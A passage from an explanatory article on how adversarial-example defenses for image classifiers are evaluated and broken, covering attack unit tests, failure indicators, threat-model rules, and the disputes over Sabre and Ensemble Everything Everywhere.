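Random noise does much less damage than the other attacks, as expected. But Square Attack, which uses no gradients, and a single step of the fast gradient sign method both do more damage than 20 steps of PGD. The accuracy in the last row cannot be the true robust accuracy, which is at most 10% because the budget is slightly above 0.5. PGD must therefore have missed adversarial examples on at least 28% of the images.

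The gradients can't all be zero, because the fast gradient sign method would then have left accuracy at 84%. More likely the loss surface is jagged, and PGD's small steps get stuck at local maxima that one large step jumps over. PGD's code may also have a bug that makes it return the last image instead of the best one. An evaluator could tell these apart by plotting the loss along PGD's path and checking whether PGD ever reached an adversarial example and then left it.

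If the paper's headline figure is the 61% from PGD, the table shows it is too high, because robust accuracy at 8/255 is at most 47%. Counting an image as robust only if the model classifies it correctly under every attack could bring that bound far lower.

### The 2019 checklist

The comparisons are part of a checklist that Carlini and colleagues published, which sorts mistakes into severe flaws, common pitfalls and pitfalls that matter only for some defenses. To avoid the severe flaws, designers must state a precise threat model, run adaptive attacks on the complete defense, release their code and trained weights, and report all attack settings. Each item is included because it would have exposed a mistake in a real evaluation.

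Designers can check in several ways whether the attack itself is broken. If a defense is randomized, they can fix the randomness at one value, and the attack should then succeed. They can also remove the components that are supposed to provide robustness. If the remaining network still seems robust, something else in it is probably interfering with the attack. They should also try any new attack on defenses that others have already broken, or on models deliberately built to be weak.

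### A unit test for attacks

Zimmermann and colleagues turned this last idea into a standard procedure. Programmers use unit tests to check a piece of code on a case where they know the right result. Here the code is the attack, and the known result is an adversarial example that the evaluators have planted. For each test image x, the test works like this:

1. Keep every layer of the defended network except the last. These layers turn an image into a list of numbers, called features.
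2. Make 999 random altered copies of x inside the perturbation budget, and label them and x itself "0".
3. Make one more copy by moving every pixel up or down by the full budget, and label it "1".
4. Train a new last layer that separates the two labels perfectly by their features. If that is impossible, skip the image.
5. Run the paper's original attack on the new network, starting from x. It succeeds if it finds a permitted image that the network labels "1".

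The copy from step 3 is such an image, so if the attack fails, the cause is the attack itself. Most of the network is unchanged, so whatever hindered the attack on the original defense will probably hinder it here too. The researchers also rescale the new layer's weights so that its logits fall in the original range, since unusually large logits can make an attack fail. The test score is the share of images on which the attack succeeds, and the pass mark is 0.95.

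The researchers applied the test to 13 published defenses, using 512 CIFAR-10 images. Eleven of the original evaluations failed, including those of k-Winners-Take-All and mixup inference. Others had already broken nine of these eleven defenses. The remaining two gave the test a chance to find something new:

- **A training method by Sarkar and colleagues.** The original attack scored 0.04. Its code let some of the network's internal statistics change during the attack. With those frozen and 75 PGD steps instead of 20, the score rose to 1.0 and the defense's accuracy fell from 60.15% to at most 1%.
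- **A detector by Yang and colleagues.** The original attack ignored the detector and scored 0.26. A new attack that also imitated the features of an ordinary image scored 0.99 and cut robust accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

Detectors need a second version of the test, because an attack that ignores the detector may pass the first if the detector rarely rejects anything. The second version is inverted, so the attack must find a planted example that the detector does reject. An attack that takes the detector into account can pass both versions.

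All 13 defenses turned out to be much weaker than reported, so the result shows how well the test catches bad evaluations, not how common they are. The test missed two of them. In one, the attack tried to move the network away from its own answer rather than from the correct label, so on images the network already got wrong, it sometimes corrected the mistake. The test can't catch this because its new network always labels the starting image correctly. In the other, the planted examples were so easy to find that random guessing succeeded more than 75% of the time.

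The evaluator can make the test harder by moving the new network's decision boundary closer to the planted example. On one defense, the original PGD attack had left the network with 32.32% accuracy, while a stronger attack, FAB, left it with only 0.71%. As the test got harder, PGD's success rate fell while FAB's stayed near 100%. But a test can be so easy that a weak attack passes. Zimmermann and colleagues therefore recommend starting with the hardest setting, relaxing it until the attack almost always succeeds, and then checking that random guessing does much worse.

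A successful attack is still valid if it fails the test. Four of the improved attacks that had broken these defenses still scored below 0.95. The adversarial examples they found were real, but a stronger attack could probably find more.

In *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, Jung and Szyller (2026) also plant examples, but to test the network instead of the attack. They pick training images close to a decision boundary, give them a wrong label, and train the network on them. They then measure how often a small perturbation restores the original answer. For an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, this worked on 91.10% of the planted images the network had learned, while an ordinary attack succeeded on 36.82% of correctly classified images. The gap partly reflects how they chose the images, so it doesn't mean the ordinary attack was weak.

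### Indicators of attack failure

The unit test can show that an attack is weak, but not why. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) presents six automatic alarms, each linked to a likely remedy.

| Problem | When the alarm goes off | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| No usable gradient | The gradient is zero or computing it causes an error | BPDA |
| Unstable loss | The loss varies by 10% or more very close to the image | Average over randomness or nearby points, as in EOT |
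| Silent success | The attack found an adversarial example but returned a later image that isn't one | Return the best image |
| Unfinished search | The last ten steps brought 1% or more of the total improvement | More steps or a larger step size |
| Failed transfer | The result fools a simplified copy of the defense but not the defense itself | Include every component in the attack |
| Failure without a limit | The attack fails even with an unlimited budget | Change the loss |

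To check for an unstable loss, the method draws 100 random points within an L2 distance of 0.001 and computes

V = average of |L₀ − Lᵢ| / |L₀|, capped at 1

L₀ is the loss at the image, and Lᵢ is the loss at each random point nearby. If L₀ is 0.50 and the losses at three of these points are 0.80, 0.30 and 0.55, the relative differences are 60%, 40% and 10%. Their average is 37%, well above the 10% threshold, so a gradient computed at the image poorly predicts how the loss changes even close to the image.

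To detect an unfinished search, the method tracks the best loss found so far. If that loss rises from 0.5 to 2.0 over the whole run, and from 1.7 to 2.0 in the last ten steps, those steps produced 20% of the total gain (0.3 of 1.5). The attack should then have run longer.

Pintor and colleagues were the first to describe silent success, and found it in the PGD code of four widely used software libraries. Silent success can make a defense look better as the number of steps grows, because a longer attack has more chances to find an adversarial example and then move away from it. When they repeated the original attack on a defense that randomly transforms its inputs, silent success occurred on 33% of images.

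They tested the alarms on seven defenses, using 100 images for each network. Every original evaluation set off at least one alarm, while PGD attacks on an undefended network and an adversarially trained one set off none. After the remedies were applied, accuracy under attack fell from 67% to 9% for k-Winners-Take-All and from 75% to 3% for a detector called Deep Neural Rejection. Two alarms still went off for k-Winners-Take-All. The attack on it was probably still too weak, since Tramèr and colleagues had reduced the accuracy of similar networks to almost 0%.

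The alarm for an attack that fails even with no limit on the perturbation is harder to interpret. It went off for all six newer defenses that Pintor and colleagues tested with APGD, and they called those evaluations unreliable. Five of the defenses came from RobustBench, where outside attacks have since barely lowered the scores of most networks. An attack that gets stuck far from the original image may still search thoroughly within a limit of 8/255, so this alarm is a reason to try another loss but doesn't prove that the reported figure is wrong.

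### Plots of the loss surface

Evaluators can also look at the loss directly. They choose a direction d₁ from the image toward an adversarial example, or toward the point where the attack ended, and a second direction d₂ at right angles to it. They then plot

L(f(x + α·d₁ + β·d₂), y)

for a grid of values of α and β. A smooth slope is easy for PGD to follow. A flat area gives it no direction, and sharp spikes mean that the gradient changes completely from one point to the next. If the defense is random, averaging the loss over many runs shows whether a smoother surface lies underneath.

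*Keep It Real* includes plots of the loss surface for a defense that compresses and rebuilds images. One version of the defense had a spiky surface, which the paper interprets as a sign of gradient masking. The plots help explain why an attack fails, but they are weaker evidence that a defense is sound. A plot for a CIFAR-10 image covers only two directions in a 3,072-dimensional space, and readers have to judge by eye whether the surface is too rough.

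### What a passed test is worth

These tests can expose a weak attack, but none can prove that an attack is strong enough. Pintor and colleagues compare them to software tests, which find known kinds of bugs without showing that a program has none.

An evaluation can pass a check for gradient obfuscation because the gradients are obfuscated. *MemLoss* (2025) reports that more PGD steps and restarts barely lowered a network's accuracy, and concludes that the attack was close to full strength and free of gradient obfuscation. But if a defense's gradients are all zero, PGD also gets the same result after 10 steps as after 1,000, so one would expect stable accuracy from both a robust network and a completely masked one. The paper's AutoAttack results are better evidence because they include an attack that doesn't use gradients.

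A designer can also pass a comparison with black-box attacks, which don't use gradients, by running those attacks badly. *Efficient Adversarial Malware Defense via Trust-Based Raw Override and Confidence-Adaptive Bit-Depth Reduction* (2025) reports that black-box attacks did no better than gradient attacks, and takes this as a sign of "genuine robustness rather than gradient masking". Its two black-box attacks used 2,847 and 1,923 queries on average. Carlini and colleagues write that such attacks often need over 100,000 queries on images. Malware detection is a different task, but the comparison means little unless the black-box attacks had enough queries to succeed.

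Many robust networks produce perturbations that look meaningful to humans, but such perturbations don't prove that a network is robust. Some designers treat them as evidence. They reason that if an unlimited attack turns a blank image into something that looks like a cat, the network has apparently learned what cats look like, and the attack can clearly make progress. Tramèr and colleagues counted similar pictures in favor of one defense. However, in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) found very little robustness in a defense with strikingly human-looking gradients, and they point out that ME-Net had shown the same combination.

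### The checklist in 2025 and 2026

Carlini and colleagues begin their checklist by telling readers not to follow it mindlessly. An evaluator can tick the item on gradient-free attacks by running any such attack, even one unsuited to the defense. The items that require thought, such as working out which attack could defeat the defense, are much harder for a reviewer to check.

Several defense papers from 2025 and 2026 include a short section that uses a few of the tests to try to rule out gradient masking. *DRIFT* (2025) measures the size of the gradients and compares them with the actual change in loss over small distances. The gradients were neither tiny nor huge, and they closely matched the change in loss. This is good evidence against missing or wrong gradients, but the largest distance tested was 0.01 in L2. An adversary with an L∞ budget of 4/255 can move a 224 by 224 pixel color image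 about 6 in L2, and the check doesn't show whether the gradient is a useful guide over that distance.

Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation*, ran a wider set of checks on a small module that they add to adversarially trained networks. They varied the number of steps from 1 to 200 and the budget from 2/255 to 64/255, and compared white-box with black-box attacks. They also avoided the kind of operation that had masked gradients in k-Winners-Take-All. Their CIFAR-10 results with standard adversarial training come out in the expected order:

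| Attack | Accuracy without the module | Accuracy with the module | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign method | 56.96% | 62.43% | 5.47 |
| PGD, 20 steps | 49.12% | 58.66% | 9.54 |
| PGD, 100 steps | 47.51% | 57.01% | 9.50 |
| AutoAttack | 44.28% | 47.28% | 3.00 |

The rows are consistent with one another, but the module's gain shrinks by two thirds under AutoAttack. The 100-step PGD attack overestimated the robustness of the network with the module by at least 9.7 points, and that of the network without it by at least 3.2. The module therefore made PGD less reliable, and an adaptive attack might reduce the remaining three-point gain further. Comparing the gain across attacks of different strength exposes this problem, which the basic ordering tests miss.

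Other researchers are automating the checks. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) describes software that looks for gradient masking before running compute-intensive attacks, and reports that 92% of its flags were correct. That figure doesn't show how many masked networks the software missed, which matters more to anyone relying on it to rule out masking.

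## What counts as breaking a claim

Warning signs can discredit an evaluation, but only adversarial examples can refute the robustness claim itself. Critics and designers mostly agree on which examples count, though critics wrote most of the rules and designers have objected to some of them.

### Staying within the threat model

If a paper claims robustness to L2 changes of up to 1.5, an attack has to stay within that distance to break the claim. Carlini and colleagues describe a critic who instead fools the defense with L∞ changes of less than 0.1. Changing every pixel of an MNIST digit by 0.1 moves it an L2 distance of 2.8, so the critic's changes may be well over the claimed limit. Carlini and colleagues call such results important because they show that the defense may have limited practical use, but don't count them as a break.

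Athalye and colleagues explain that critics can often find imperceptible adversarial examples by ignoring the limits that a defense's designers stated for attacks. These examples don't show that the designers measured robustness wrongly, but a successful attack within the limits does, because the designers should have found it in their own evaluation.

One objection to counting only attacks within the threat model is that real adversaries aren't bound by it. A designer could also choose a threat model so narrow that the claim is true but useless. The rule allows this because it concerns only whether a claim is true. Critics can still dispute the threat model separately, and Carlini and colleagues ask that any defense proposed for security reasons describe a realistic adversary.

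A designer who claims general robustness loses most of this protection. Carlini and colleagues recommend also testing such defenses against rotations, shifts, random noise and image damage that occurs in practice. Athalye and colleagues prefer specific claims, such as 90% accuracy under L∞ changes of up to 0.031 against an attacker with full white-box access.

### What a defender may keep secret

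Under Kerckhoffs' principle, critics may assume that the adversary knows the defense's algorithm. Carlini and colleagues apply this even to black-box threat models, in which the adversary doesn't have the weights. Mądry and colleagues likewise hid only the weights in the black-box stage of their MNIST challenge.

A defender may keep a secret if it is easy to replace after a leak and if queries reveal nothing about it. Random numbers meet both conditions if the defense draws new ones for each input. The adversary may know the distribution they come from, but learning one draw doesn't help with the next. A critic who used advance knowledge of the draws would therefore break the rules.

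A fixed random vector added to the network's output fails the second condition. Suppose the network gives an image the logits (5.0, 2.0, 1.0) and the defended system returns (5.3, 1.6, 1.2). An adversary who has the network can run it on the same image and subtract:

(5.3, 1.6, 1.2) − (5.0, 2.0, 1.0) = (0.3, −0.4, 0.2)

The adversary has learned the whole secret from one query and can remove it from every later answer. The defender can easily choose a new vector, but the adversary can learn that one with one more query.

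Secrecy does slow real attackers down, which is the case against the principle. Companies rely on it, and Zhang (2026) notes in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* that they may keep their protections out of the academic literature for that reason. But nobody outside the company can measure how much a secret algorithm helps, and a company can't replace a leaked algorithm as quickly as a leaked key. Secrecy may be a sensible extra precaution for a deployed system, but a published accuracy figure that depends on it is poorly supported.

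### Attacks nobody has tried

A paper that reports 60% accuracy under PGD and Square Attack shows how the defense performs against those two attacks. To claim security from this result, the defense's designers have to argue that other attacks within the threat model, including future ones, would not lower accuracy further.

Critics ask designers to try hard to defeat their own defense, and they accept the claim provisionally if the attempt fails. They don't ask for experiments to cover attacks that don't exist yet, which designers can reasonably say is impossible. Athalye and colleagues compare the final adaptive attack to a machine-learning test set. A designer who keeps changing the defense until one particular attack fails has, in effect, trained on the test data.

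A more practical objection is that many attackers probably use whatever tools they can download, so a defense against known attacks has some value. Carlini and colleagues, however, see "no justification" for studying an adversary who is unaware of the defense. Carlini and Wagner included such an adversary in their 2017 study of detectors, but only to show that some detectors failed even against this adversary. They now regret not saying so and ask others not to cite the study in support of that threat model.

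A company whose attackers copy existing tools could truthfully report how its defense performs against those tools, so "no justification" goes too far in that case. The company would need to say that the figure applies only to those tools, and to expect the figure to become outdated once attackers learn about the defense.

### When a partial break is enough

An attack breaks a robustness claim if it shows that the reported accuracy is too high, even if it doesn't reduce accuracy to zero. In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues aimed to show this for thirteen defenses. For most of them, they reduced accuracy to that of a baseline, meaning a comparable network without the new component.

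Whether a drop in accuracy breaks a claim depends on the baseline. The new attack lowered the accuracy of mixup inference, a defense, by only about 13 points, but that was nine tenths of the gain the defense's designers had claimed over the same network without it.

The verdict on a defense can depend on the baseline it is compared with. ME-Net's published figures were wrong both with and without adversarial training. With it, ME-Net did worse than adversarial training alone. Without it, the critics reduced ME-Net's accuracy from 35% to 15%, which is still better than an ordinary network would do. They also attacked that version's classifier without the step that deletes and rebuilds pixels, and could not get its accuracy below 10%. They found this remarkable for a network with no adversarial training, and accepted that training on damaged images might teach a network somewhat more robust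 features.

When an attack has no fixed budget, evaluators compare the size of the change it needs with and without the defense. The speech-recognition detector that Tramèr and colleagues attacked raised the median L∞ change needed from 41 to 46, on a scale of 65,536 sound levels. An increase of about 12% hardly justifies calling the system defended.

Researchers have not agreed on how far accuracy must fall before a correction counts as a break. The small reductions that outsiders achieved on the MNIST challenge network, for example, support the original claim more than they damage it. Even when the reduction is small, Carlini and colleagues expect later papers to use the corrected figure. If a defense claimed 99% accuracy and someone has reduced it to 80%, they write, "the original result is wrong," so later papers should compare against 80%.

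### Attacks that take days

Athalye and colleagues consider artificial limits on an attacker's computation meaningless, though designers sometimes argue that an attack takes too much computation to worry about. They count two defenses as equally robust if an attack takes one second on one and ten seconds on the other but leaves both with the same accuracy. Carlini and colleagues add that few realistic adversaries could compute 100 steps of gradient descent but not 1,000.

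Robust accuracy depends on whether a harmful input exists within the budget, not on how long it takes to find one. A defense that only makes the search ten times slower is therefore easy to judge. The case is less clear when an attack takes days of GPU time per image, because the defense has surely made the attacker's work harder.

Whether an attack's cost matters depends on the adversary. Suppose an attack needs three days per image on a processor that rents for $2 an hour, for a total of $144. A spammer who needs thousands of different images might give up, while a person trying to get past a single identity check would probably pay. A designer could claim robustness against the spammer, but would have to state the cost as part of the threat model and accept that a faster attack would refute the claim.

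Cryptography also relies on attacks requiring too much computation, but there the attacker's work grows far faster than the defender's. Each bit added to a key doubles the work of trying every key and adds almost none for the defender. Defenses for neural networks have given the defender a much smaller advantage. Tramèr and colleagues dealt with ME-Net's randomness by averaging 40 gradients at each step, which makes a step take about 40 times as much computation. Better hardware can offset a factor of that size, and a better attack can make practical a search that seemed infeasible, as EOT did against random resizing.

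A slow defense may also have a higher published accuracy simply because people have tested it less. One version of ME-Net takes about a second to process each image, and adversarial training for it would have taken around ten years of processor time. Tramèr and colleagues had no adversarially trained copy of this version, so they did not test one. They also stopped attacking mixup inference at 43.9% accuracy because of the computation required, although they thought more steps or repetitions would probably lower the figure.

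A limit on queries is easier to justify than a limit on computation, because the defender can enforce it. An online service can count requests and block an account, but it cannot control an attacker's own computers. Some defenses store past queries and reject new ones that look too similar, since black-box attacks usually send long series of nearly identical images. *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (2023) disputes the protection these defenses offer, while keeping their assumption that the attacker can only query the model.

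### The burden of proof

All these rules put most of the work on the designer, and Zhang argues that this discourages defense research. Zhang classified the papers cited in 16 reviews of AI security and privacy and found 644 attack papers and 518 defense papers, a ratio of 1.24 to 1. In 15 other surveys, the ratio averaged 2.15 to 1.

According to Zhang, part of the reason is that attack and defense papers face different standards. An attack paper needs only one success, which may be against a single model in a setting that suits the attack. A defense must work on many models and datasets, against attackers who adapt to it, without making the system much slower or less accurate. In Zhang's words, defensive claims are "implicitly universal, whereas attack claims need only be existential." A defense paper is also harder to publish, partly because a later attack may overturn it.

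These counts are weak evidence about disputes over adversarial examples. They vary greatly with the subject of the review. A review of black-box attacks cites 172 attack papers and 5 defense papers, while a review of certified robustness cites 19 and 162. Among the cited papers from NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, the large machine-learning conferences where many of the disputed defenses appeared, defenses outnumber attacks. Zhang also counts a paper as an attack paper if it demonstrates a new weakness, even in an undefended model. Papers that re-test published defenses are much rarer. Carlini and colleagues estimated in 2019 that there was one for every ten papers proposing a defense.

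The main reply to Zhang is that the asymmetry lies in the claim itself. For a single image x with correct label y, the two sides assert:

- **Designer:** for every x′ with D(x, x′) ≤ ε, f(x′) = y
- **Critic:** there is an x′ with D(x, x′) ≤ ε and f(x′) ≠ y

A critic can disprove a designer's robustness claim with one successful attack, but no number of failed attacks proves the claim. Athalye and colleagues described this asymmetry in 2018 and did not treat it as unfair. More lenient reviewers would not change it, because an adversary facing the deployed system also needs only one method that works.

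Zhang's contrast makes the critic's job sound too easy, because most claims concern accuracy over a whole test set, and a single adversarial example refutes very little. If a paper claims 60% robust accuracy on 1,000 images, the critic has to make the network fail on more than 400 of them.

Zhang also complains that many attack papers choose convenient conditions and exaggerate the danger. This is a fair criticism. An attack paper that claims to defeat a whole class of defenses needs evidence about the whole class, too. In one respect, each side already takes on the harder task. Attack papers usually report targeted attacks, which are harder to carry out, while defense papers usually report results against untargeted attacks, which are harder to withstand.

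Zhang is probably right that the burden discourages people from defense research, but proposes no specific remedy. Carlini suggests one in *Are Adversarial Example Defenses Improving*. He writes that reviewers reject good defenses with restricted threat models because they want impressive results under every threat model, and that papers claiming such results are basically always wrong. Accepting more papers with modest claims would help designers without weakening the standard of evidence, since narrower claims need less support.

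### How critics and designers settle disputes

Critics often contact a defense's designers before publishing. Tramèr and colleagues wrote to the designers of all thirteen defenses before submitting their paper and offered them code or adversarial examples. Every team but one acknowledged that the attacks worked, and that team had not answered the first message.

If a critic shares the adversarial examples, the defense's designers can check the attack without trusting the critic's code. They can measure the size of each change, run their own network on the altered images and count the errors. Contacting the designers early can also expose the critic's own mistakes, such as the incorrect reimplementation of stochastic activation pruning that stayed in the literature for two years.

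That error was possible because the critics had to rebuild the defense themselves. Athalye and colleagues found complete source code for only four of the defenses in their 2018 study, and they spent five times as long rebuilding defenses as attacking them. By 2020, Tramèr and colleagues could get the code for all thirteen defenses they studied, either publicly or on request. Carlini and colleagues ask designers to release the exact trained weights used in the paper as well as the code. Otherwise neither side can tell whether a lower figure comes from a better attack or a different network.

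Designers who disagree with a critic can publish a reply, as the CLEVER team did, or argue in a public thread, as DeepSec's developers did. Some accept the attack in print, as the designers of defensive distillation did. Others revise the defense, as Sabre's designers did repeatedly, and the critic then has to decide whether to attack the new version.

Carlini (2024) gives his account of that dispute in *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024*. He emailed the designers six times in six weeks to ask for details of a promised fix, then asked the conference's program chairs for help. When that also produced nothing new, he published his criticism two weeks before the conference, although some people he respected had tried to talk him out of it.

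A leaderboard can record a correction even if the two sides still disagree. RobustBench does this in its column for the best known accuracy, but its entry conditions exclude many of the disputed defenses, so those have no entry to update.

### What conferences do about a broken defense

Machine-learning researchers publish much of their work at conferences, and the largest ones do very little when a published result turns out to be wrong. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) write in *Position* that these conferences generally have no editorial board that can remove a paper and no way to attach a correction. No one can force authors to withdraw a paper, and researchers rarely do so voluntarily, even after admitting a mistake. Journals, by contrast, can publish corrections and force retractions.

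ICML's *Peer-review Ethics* requires authors who discover a significant error before the final version appears to tell the program chairs and either correct or retract the paper. That rule doesn't cover an attack that an outsider publishes a year later. ICML also allows authors to retract a paper after the deadline for final versions, but leaves the request up to them.

Some conference publishers have more formal procedures. ACM, the computing society behind the security conference CCS, has a policy on withdrawal, correction, retraction and removal that covers conference papers. But retraction is an awkward remedy for a broken defense, because the designers may have run their attacks honestly and reported the results correctly, and the paper may still contain a useful idea. A notice beside the paper with the defense's accuracy under the new attack and a link to that attack would usually be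 enough.

Without such notices, readers have to find the criticism themselves. ICLR allows public comments on papers, but Schaeffer and colleagues say that few people see these comments and that they carry little weight. Critiques published separately don't reach many readers either. The online journal Distill published a critique of the well-known 2019 paper *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, which has received 2% as many citations as the paper itself.

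In a 2025 NeurIPS position paper, Schaeffer and colleagues propose that conferences create a "Refutations and Critiques" track, where reviewers would assess criticism of earlier papers with the original authors taking part. They chose the name over "Reproducibility" because a result can be reproducible and still support a misleading conclusion. In a robustness evaluation, for example, someone who repeats a badly designed attack may get exactly the accuracy reported in the paper even if the defense has no robustness.

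NeurIPS has since taken a step in this direction, though under the other name. In May 2026, it announced that the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge would become an official track at that year's conference in December (NeurIPS, 2026). According to NeurIPS's *MLRC 2026*, papers must first pass review at the journal TMLR. The track welcomes failed reproductions and studies that test the limits of a published claim, so an adaptive attack on an earlier defense could qualify. The track gives critics a place to present their work, but it doesn't add a correction to the original paper.

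The track may also make this work more attractive. NeurIPS acknowledges that the field's emphasis on novelty gives people little reward for checking published results. Carlini says he has broken more than 30 published defenses and is surprised that dozens of others aren't competing to do the same. In 2024 he offered to buy dinner for anyone who breaks a defense from one of the four top security conferences before he does.

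## Two disputes in full: Sabre and Ensemble Everything Everywhere

Mistakes in attack code can make a defense look stronger or weaker than it is. Sabre, a weak defense, looked strong because of mistakes in its designers' attacks. A mistake in the critics' attack on Ensemble Everything Everywhere made that defense look even weaker than it was.

### Sabre's impossible figures

Alec Diallo and Paul Patras presented *Sabre* at the 2024 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy (S&P), one of the top computer security conferences. *Sabre* proposed cleaning each image before classification by filtering its frequency spectrum and then reconstructing it. The filtering is meant to weaken the components most likely to carry an adversary's noise.

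Their headline evidence included an accuracy of 92.66% on MNIST at an L∞ budget of 0.5. By the gray-image argument, no classifier can do better at that budget than always naming the most common digit, which is "1", at just over 11% of the MNIST test set. The attack behind the 92.66% must therefore have missed adversarial examples on at least four images in five. (Carlini puts the figure at "over 60%" in a blog post about the dispute, which is also far above the limit.)

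Another result showed 83% accuracy on unaltered images and 94% under attack. At 83%, the network misclassifies 17 images in 100, so it must have classified at least 11 of those 17 correctly under attack. According to Carlini, the designers explained that Sabre removes noise from its inputs, which makes it more accurate. Carlini replied that returning the original image unchanged would then be a stronger attack than the one they had used.

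Reviewers had let similar contradictions through before. Carlini describes a defense published at S&P the previous year. Its designers reported that an attack with a budget of 2.5 succeeded only about 30% of the time, but pixels range from 0 to 1, so a budget of 1 lets an adversary replace any image with any other. They also reported robustness to an adversary who could overwrite the central 90% of the image, where almost all MNIST digits are.

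### Four versions of Sabre

In the first released version of Sabre, the designers' attack applied BPDA to the whole cleaning step. BPDA makes sense for a component with no useful gradient, but software could compute real gradients through Sabre's cleaning step. When Carlini deleted the BPDA wrapper from one line and left the rest of the attack unchanged, accuracy fell to 0%.

The designers answered that their code release had been incomplete, and they published a new version. It contained a component that the paper had not described, which rounds the values in the image. The line of code that Carlini published shows how coarse the rounding is. The number of decimal places depends on the perturbation budget ε:

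decimals = −floor(log₁₀(1.25 · ε)) − 1, but never below 0 or above 1

For the usual MNIST budget of 0.3, 1.25 · ε is 0.375, whose logarithm is about −0.43. This rounds down to −1, so the formula gives 0 decimals. With pixels scaled from 0 to 1, the new component therefore rounds every pixel to black or white. The same binarization gives even an ordinary MNIST network much of its measured robustness, so any robustness that this version showed on MNIST would be weak evidence for the paper's spectral filtering.

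For the CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255, the formula gives one decimal place, so values round to the nearest tenth, which offers much less protection. The rounding thresholds are 0.1 apart, and an adversary can push a value across a threshold if it lies within about 0.031 on either side. If pixel values are spread evenly, about 63% of them are close enough to be pushed across.

Rounding normally has a derivative of zero, which stops a gradient attack. The designers' code used a "differentiable" rounding function instead, but its gradients pointed the wrong way. A simplified version shows how that can happen. Suppose a function rounds x to the nearest tenth and then subtracts a tiny multiple of x:

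r(x) = round(x) − 0.001 · x

For x = 0.42 it returns 0.39958, which is almost exactly the correct 0.4. But between jumps, the only part that changes with x is the last term, so the derivative is −0.001. If the loss rises at a rate of 2 as the rounded pixel gets brighter, the chain rule gives

2 × (−0.001) = −0.002

PGD uses only the sign of this number, so its tiny size doesn't matter, but the minus sign makes the attack darken a pixel it should brighten. The same reversal happens at every pixel, so each step tends to help the network instead of hurting it. A gradient of exactly zero would have been easier to notice, since the attack would have returned the original image.

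Carlini again changed one line, adding a BPDA wrapper around the rounding function so that the backward pass treated rounding as the identity. Accuracy fell below that of a baseline. After the original evaluation had used BPDA in a place where it weakened the attack, the revised one had omitted it from the rounding function, where it was necessary.

The designers replied that this version was also incomplete and needed an adjustment to work on CIFAR-10. They supplied the code about nine weeks later, in late May 2024, three weeks after Carlini had published the first two breaks. The patch changed about 300 lines. Carlini commented out one line during the attack, and accuracy fell back to 0%. A July revision of the critique adds a fourth version of the defense, which Carlini broke with a fourth one-line change.

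None of these attacks required a new idea. Carlini called the first "entirely uninteresting" and wrote that most security defenses get broken eventually, but usually by a more inventive attack.

### What is uncontested about Sabre

Almost everything known about the dispute comes from the critic, Carlini, who quotes a reply from the designers but chose what to quote and how to frame it. Some of Carlini's case can be checked without trusting that account. The limit at a budget of 0.5 follows from simple arithmetic and applies to any classifier. The one-line changes are public, so anyone with the matching version of Sabre's code can apply them and measure the result.

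The designers also don't seem to have defended the first release as it stood. By Carlini's account, they called it incomplete and replaced it. They said they had left the missing component, a rounding step, out of the paper for lack of space and because it wasn't fundamental to the method. Carlini pointed out that it must be fundamental if it is what stops the attack. Either the paper left out something essential, or the first break stands against the method it describes. Carlini also records that the designers contradicted themselves about the rounding.

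The impossible figures are enough to show that the published Sabre paper didn't support its claim. Whether a later version of Sabre is robust is a separate question, because each revision was a new defense that needed its own evaluation. Breaking the first version could not show that the fourth was vulnerable. But after four failures, a fifth version would need much better evidence than the earlier ones had.

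### How Ensemble Everything Everywhere works

Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) based *Ensemble everything everywhere* on a theory about why adversarial examples exist. A network learns from single, sharp, still images, while a person sees a stream of slightly different views as the eyes move. Fort and Lakshminarayanan suspected that this variety makes human vision robust and tried to imitate it in a network. They later presented the work as a poster at a NeurIPS 2024 workshop on adversarial machine learning.

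The defense makes four copies of a CIFAR image at resolutions of 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels on a side, then enlarges them all to the same size. Each copy gets random noise, a random shift of up to three pixels, and small random changes in contrast and color. The network receives all four copies at once, as an image with 12 color channels instead of three.

The second component uses the network's intermediate layers. Fort and Lakshminarayanan trained a simple classifier on the output of each layer of a ResNet152, a deep image network. When they altered images to fool the last layer, the classifiers on most earlier layers still predicted the original class. Attacks on an early, middle or late layer also mostly affected nearby layers. They concluded that a vote among the layers, which they called a self-ensemble, should be hard to fool.

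This experiment leaves out the most relevant attack. An adversary who knows about the vote would look for a change that fools many layers at once, rather than target a single layer. Although the layers fail separately under separate attacks, they may still fail together under a joint one.

### The CrossMax rule

The layers vote by a rule called CrossMax, which Fort and Lakshminarayanan based on Vickrey auctions, where the winner pays the second-highest bid. It should stop one badly fooled layer from deciding the result. Suppose three layers look at a picture of a cat, and an adversary has fooled the late layer into a very confident "truck":

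| Layer | Cat | Dog | Truck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Middle | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| Late | 3 | 1 | 12 |
| Average | 4.33 | 2 | 4.67 |

An ordinary ensemble would average the logits and answer "truck". CrossMax instead begins by subtracting each layer's highest logit from all of that layer's logits, so no layer gains influence by giving large numbers:

| Layer | Cat | Dog | Truck |
|---|---|---|---|
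| Early | 0 | −1 | −3 |
| Middle | 0 | −4 | −5 |
| Late | −9 | −11 | 0 |

Next, it subtracts the highest number in each column from the whole column, which here changes only the dog column, by 1. It then takes the median of each column, or, for a self-ensemble, the number at some fixed rank such as the third highest:

| Layer | Cat | Dog | Truck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0 | 0 | −3 |
| Middle | 0 | −3 | −5 |
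| Late | −9 | −10 | 0 |
| Median | 0 | −3 | −3 |

"Cat" now wins, and making the late layer more confident in "truck" would not change that, so the adversary has to fool another layer too.

The same rule makes gradients less informative. The truck's final score of −3 comes from the early layer. If the adversary raises the middle layer's truck logit from 1 to 2, that layer's entry in the last table rises from −5 to −4, but the median stays at −3. The gradient for that change is zero, even though raising the logit far enough would make "truck" win. Fort and Lakshminarayanan saw this as an advantage, because the layer that determines a score keeps changing during an attack. But a defense can also stop PGD this way while leaving adversarial examples in place, as k-Winners-Take-All did.

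### The reported accuracy

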